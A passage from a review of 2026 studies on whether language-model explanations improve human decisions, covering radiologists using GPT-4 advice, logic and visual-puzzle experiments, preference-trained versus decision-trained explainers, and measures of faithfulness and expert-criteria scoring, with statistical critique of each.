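Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of picking one from a list.

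A control group of 24 radiologists worked without advice. The others saw advice from GPT-4. Of these, 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, 30 saw a list of the five most likely conditions (a differential diagnosis) with a short justification for each, and 23 saw a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

In a case shown by Spitzer and colleagues, a patient had a mass in the socket of a blind eye and tumours in the liver and spine. The step-by-step text correctly named a melanoma that had spread from the eye. The differential diagnosis put "metastatic carcinoma" first and didn't list melanoma.

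| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone vs no advice | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Differential diagnosis vs no advice | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 | 0.45 |
| Step-by-step vs no advice | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 | 0.001 |
| Step-by-step vs diagnosis alone | +7.2 points | 0.3 to 14.2 | 0.04 |
| Step-by-step vs differential diagnosis | +9.7 points | 3.2 to 16.3 | 0.004 |

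Other published figures narrow down the group averages. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and the radiologists who saw it gave the same diagnosis at least 90.8% of the time in those cases, so their accuracy was at least about 73%. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so their accuracy was also below 80%. The control group's accuracy was 12.2 points lower, so it was between about 60% and 68%.

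### When the model was wrong

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis (first on the list) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the reasoning given with the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis repeated GPT-4's errors more than twice as often as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise wrong advice. However, radiologists who saw a diagnosis with almost no reasoning repeated errors as rarely as the step-by-step group. The step-by-step group probably did better than they did mainly because it received correct advice more often and followed it more often.

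GPT-4's errors also differed between formats, and some wrong diagnoses are easier to believe than others. The model was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a diagnosis alone and seven with a differential diagnosis.

Because the instruction to reason step by step changed the diagnoses as well as the explanations, the experiment can't fully separate their effects. When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the other two groups with advice. They also analyzed only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with a differential diagnosis, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone and 77.6% without advice. These percentages are consistent with only eight remaining cases, so they are weak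 evidence about differences between formats, and the researchers point out that this check drops the cases where the advice mattered most.

After the last case, radiologists who had received advice rated how helpful it was. The ratings were similar for all three formats, so a hospital that relied on them would have had no reason to choose the format with the highest accuracy. But each radiologist had seen only one format, and ratings from people who had seen all three might have differed more.

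### High scores without better answers

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of explanation that had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 in their earlier study of 660 texts about electricity forecasts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 120 new explanations for 60 weekly forecasts. The same two models then acted as the readers and answered questions about the forecasts with or without an explanation. No people took part in either study.

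| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.48) |
| The same task, in the experiment with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.24 (0.68 to 2.28) |
| Predict how the forecast changes if its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) |
| Judge a new forecast after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) |
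| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.2 (p = 0.08) |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.32 (p = 0.0003) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the explanations. The interval in the second row comes from a Bayesian version of the analysis. The last two rows belong to the same task. The explanations produced no significant gain on any of the five tasks.

These results don't establish that explanations have no effect. In the first task, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.47 to 1.48. Starting from 41.7%, that means an accuracy of roughly 25% to 51%, so the explanations could have done serious harm or helped noticeably. The results did not meet the margin the researchers had set for practical equivalence. Such small differences are also unstable. In the first two rows, the same two models had the same information about the same 60 weeks, yet the explanations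 seemed to lower accuracy by 2.5 points in one experiment and raise it by 2.9 in the other.

In the second experiment, the control text was an explanation written for a different week. It was fluent and had the right format, but it contained no information about the forecast. Accuracy with this text was 45.8%. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the one for the wrong week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that a text raises confidence whatever it contains. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong, because the increase with the wrong text has a p-value of 0.051 and the lack of a significant difference between the two texts doesn't show that their effects are equal. In the first task, adding the explanation to the same data raised confidence by a similar amount, from 3.81 to 3.92,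 and that increase was not significant.

The last task produced the clearest result. The researchers altered the consumption figures behind some forecasts, so that the figures were too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones, and had new explanations written from these figures. The explanations described the misleading figures as if they made sense, and the share of unreliable forecasts that the models recognised fell by half.

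But the explanations also made the models call normal forecasts reliable more often, which suggests a general shift towards answering "reliable". This can be checked with d′, a standard measure of discrimination, which converts the two rates of answering "reliable" to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. It is 1.12 without explanations (95% for normal forecasts and 70% for altered ones) and 1.08 with them (98.3% and 85%). The models could tell the two kinds of forecast apart about as well with explanations as without, but they gave fewer warnings, which is still harmful for someone who relies on those warnings.

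Language models may be poor substitutes for human readers, because a model that can already do a task doesn't show how much an explanation helps someone who can't. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, gave people and a model the same short texts and hints, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each text. The model was right 76.4% of the time and the people 51.3%, which is close to guessing.

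### Admission questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the explanations with the best ratings also led to the best decisions. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 answered exactly six correctly, and they showed every student its answers. A quarter of the students saw only these answers, and the others also saw an explanation by the model, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability the model gave to each option.

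| Shown with the model's answer | Accuracy | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Understanding (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | – | – |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 4.00 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |

Students who saw the model's explanations were more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time. They also scored 24 percentage points higher than students who saw only the model's answer. About 16 of those points came from following correct answers more often, and the other eight came from correcting wrong ones. They still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

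The three formats ranked in the same order on rated understanding as on accuracy, but not on rated trust. Three formats can be ranked in only six ways, so one match is weak evidence that rated understanding predicts accuracy in general.

The same researchers ran a similar experiment in which 100 students had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw a model's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and none of the additions to the answer made a significant difference. Probabilities received the best ratings this time, including 4.54 out of 5 for trust.

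In another experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the model's answer and after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then stayed about the same with the explanation (48.8%). Confidence barely changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation (p = 0.01). This experiment gives better evidence than the electricity study that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate, although the sample was small and the explanation always came last.

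### Why the results differ

Much of the difference may come from what an explanation adds to the information readers already have. In the electricity study, readers had all the figures, and the explanation only put them into words. An explanation of a logic question gives readers an argument to check against the question, so even an explanation of a wrong answer can reveal the flaw in that answer. For a puzzle made of shapes, readers have to translate the words back into pictures.

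The readers differed too. The students earned money for each correct answer, which gave them a strong incentive to think. The radiologists received a fixed payment and had years of training. Language models don't earn money or get tired, and each of the two in the electricity study read texts written by itself or the other.

The share of correct advice also affects which format wins. If the model is right in a share $c$ of cases, readers follow correct answers at a rate $a$ and correct wrong ones at a rate $r$, then

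$$\text{accuracy} = c\,a + (1-c)\,r$$

In the visual puzzles, students who saw a written explanation followed 84.2% of the model's correct answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. For students who saw probabilities, these figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. The model was right 60% of the time, so the students' accuracy was 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities. If the model had been right 90% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been 77.4% with explanations and 72.0% with probabilities. The two formats would lead to equal accuracy if the model were right about 72% of the time. The differences in $a$ and $r$ were not statistically significant, so this is only an illustration, but researchers should report both rates so that a hospital can work out the likely result for a model with a different error rate.

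Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these influences, because the type of task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed at once.

### Training on preferences and training on decisions

The studies described so far compare a few ready-made formats. Shu and colleagues instead trained one copy of a language model to write explanations that people prefer and another to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. The readers, non-expert volunteers on a public website, had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a social-media post, with the help of hints such as "Look for overly long paragraphs".

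For the first version, 1,819 people made 18,891 choices, each between two sets of hints. The researchers trained a program to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the language model. For the second version, they collected 21,263 decisions about who had written a post and trained the program to predict whether a reader would decide correctly.

People preferred the first version's hints to those of an untrained model 62.2% of the time. But in the final experiment, readers with these hints were right only 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for readers with hints from the version trained on decisions. Readers who saw only the post were right about 50% of the time. The researchers assigned readers to versions at random, but not all versions were on the website at the same time, so part of the gap could reflect changes in who visited.

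The preference data may explain why the first version helped so little. For some posts written by an AI, one set of hints pointed to an AI author and the other to a human, and people chose the correct set 50.8% of the time. They didn't know who had written the post, so they could hardly favour hints for being correct. When one set was more than 50 words longer than the other, they chose the longer one 58.7% of the time.

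The second version's hints may have worked largely by giving away the answer, so its better results don't necessarily mean that its explanations were better reasoned. For posts by an AI, 81.4% of its hints pointed towards an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other version. Such hints help readers when the model is right but mislead them when it is wrong.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

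An explanation can be convincing, faithful to how the model reached its answer, or helpful to the reader without being the other two. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching a case to similar ones in its training data, then justify it with textbook reasoning. A doctor could still use that reasoning to check the diagnosis, even though it doesn't describe what the model did. A complete record of the model's calculations would be faithful but useless to the doctor.

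| Quality | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does the explanation convince its readers? | Ratings by the intended readers |
| Faithfulness | Does it report what determined the output? | Experiments on the model |
| Usefulness | Do readers do better with it? | A randomised comparison of decisions with known correct answers |

*Quality Without Usefulness* and the logic experiment both concern the step from the first row to the third. Neither tested whether the explanations were faithful.

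### Changing the factors that an explanation cites

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness by experiment. They gave eight language models invented clients, each with 18 details such as age, income and financial goals. The models matched each client with one of 13 financial advisers and named the three details that had influenced the choice most. In a second task, the models rated the risk of a message to a chatbot from 1 to 5 and named its three riskiest features.

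For each detail $f$, the researchers changed it, left everything else alone and asked the model again three times. They then did the reverse, keeping $f$ and hiding the other details. This gives two scores:

$$\text{necessity}(f) = \text{share of answers that change when } f \text{ changes}$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(f) = \text{share of answers that stay the same when only } f \text{ remains}$$

Suppose a model says it chose an adviser because of the client's age. If the researchers change the age from 30 to 75 and the model picks a different adviser in two of three attempts, age has a necessity score of 2/3. If the model never picks a different adviser, the score is 0, and the claim that age was necessary is hard to believe. Necessity and sufficiency scores are both needed because a message may contain two features that would each justify the highest risk rating. Removing either one leaves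 the rating unchanged, so neither is necessary, although each is sufficient.

The order in which the models listed the three details only partly matched each detail's measured influence. For the choice of adviser, the average rank correlation was 0.35 with both the necessity and sufficiency scores. For the risk ratings, it was 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. In about 58% of the adviser explanations, at least one detail the model hadn't named scored higher than the lowest-scoring detail it had named.

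That last figure makes the explanations look worse than they are. It compares the highest of 15 scores for unnamed details with the lowest of three for named ones, and each score comes from three attempts, so chance would produce some of these cases even if the explanations were perfect. If the models had named three details at random, and no scores were tied, an unnamed detail would have scored higher than at least one named detail in all but one of 816 cases. The explanations therefore contained information about the models' behaviour, but not enough for readers to assume that the three named details were the most influential.

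The result also depends on how much the researchers change the feature. In the risk task, replacing the first-named feature with a very different one changed the rating 71% of the time, compared with 31% when the replacement was another example of the same kind of risk. Pawar and colleagues note that their method doesn't reveal the model's internal calculations, and they did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone. The method also required the models to choose from a fixed list of names. For free text, someone would first have to decide which part of the input each sentence refers to.

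### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

An explanation can also be faithful and convincing but rely on details that a specialist would ignore. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this without asking experts to rate every text. T-FIX is a collection of seven tasks in medicine, psychology and astronomy, such as predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each task, a language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria, which specialists then corrected. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 increases the risk.

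Another language model then scores each explanation in three stages.

1. It splits the text into single claims, such as "the patient is 72 years old".
2. It filters out claims that are irrelevant or that the patient's data don't support, and groups the rest by the criterion they relate to.
3. It compares each group with its criterion and gives 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none.

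Each claim takes the best score among its groups, or 0 if the model has filtered it out or found no matching criterion. The score of the explanation is the average over all $n$ claims:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

An explanation with six complete matches, two partial ones and one irrelevant claim would score 7/9, or 0.78. An explanation that mentioned only the patient's age could score 1. The average penalises irrelevant claims but not omissions, so it can't replace a rating for completeness.

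A high score also doesn't mean the conclusion is right. "The patient is not at risk because they are 37" counts as a complete match, since it applies the age criterion correctly, even if that patient goes on to develop sepsis. This may be one reason the scores were mostly unrelated to whether the models' answers were correct. Havaldar and colleagues suggest instead that today's models don't rely on expert reasoning. The scores alone can't show that, because they measure the content of the explanations rather than how the models reached their answers.

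Six doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the experts, checked the language model's scoring by annotating 35 explanations, and they largely agreed with it. The experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims per task. This is a small test, and for most tasks the criteria reflect the views of very few specialists. The researchers did not test whether high-scoring explanations improve practitioners' decisions and leave that to future work.

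### The case for ratings

The main argument for collecting ratings, even when decisions are what matter, is that they require less data. A decision is either right or wrong, so it carries less information than a score, and detecting small effects takes very large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 65% to 70%, researchers would need about 1,370 independent decisions in each group. The half-point difference in ratings in the earlier example needed only about 32 pairs. A team with ten versions of a prompt can't run ten experiments with a hundred radiologists, but it can ask a few radiologists to rate the versions and then test how the highest-rated one affects decisions.

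Rating explanations also lets experts catch visible errors, including rare ones that would hardly affect average accuracy. An expert doesn't need an experiment to reject an explanation that recommends a dangerous dose for a patient. The legal scholars who looked up GPT-4's court cases found invented contents this way.

Some qualities are matters of judgement. If readers find a text unclear, an automatic measure can't show that they are wrong. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses human ratings of coherence and trustworthiness for this reason. Readers can judge for themselves whether a text is coherent, but whether they can rely on it depends on how often it is right. Some decisions, such as whether to continue a burdensome treatment, have no correct answer, and the reader's own view of whether an explanation helped may then be the best evidence available.

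Accurate quality scores can help readers directly. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), users saw explanations with a score for how likely each was to be accurate. Users made better decisions when the scores matched the actual error rates more closely, and this match accounted for about 60% of the differences in their accuracy. That figure is imprecise because it comes from comparing only a handful of scoring methods.

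To test whether expert ratings can substitute for measuring readers' decisions, researchers need several explanations of each case, some good and some bad. Experts rate them all, other readers each see one at random, and the researchers check whether the higher-rated explanations of a case lead to more correct decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* could not run this test, because all its explanations were of the kind that had scored well.

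A weak correlation in such a test could simply reflect noisy measurements. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{ratings}}\;\rho_{\text{decisions}}}$$

The average rating of five pathologists in the earlier study had a reliability of at most 0.44. If the decisions had the same reliability and the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.22. They need enough raters and readers per explanation to estimate both reliabilities before concluding that ratings don't predict decisions.
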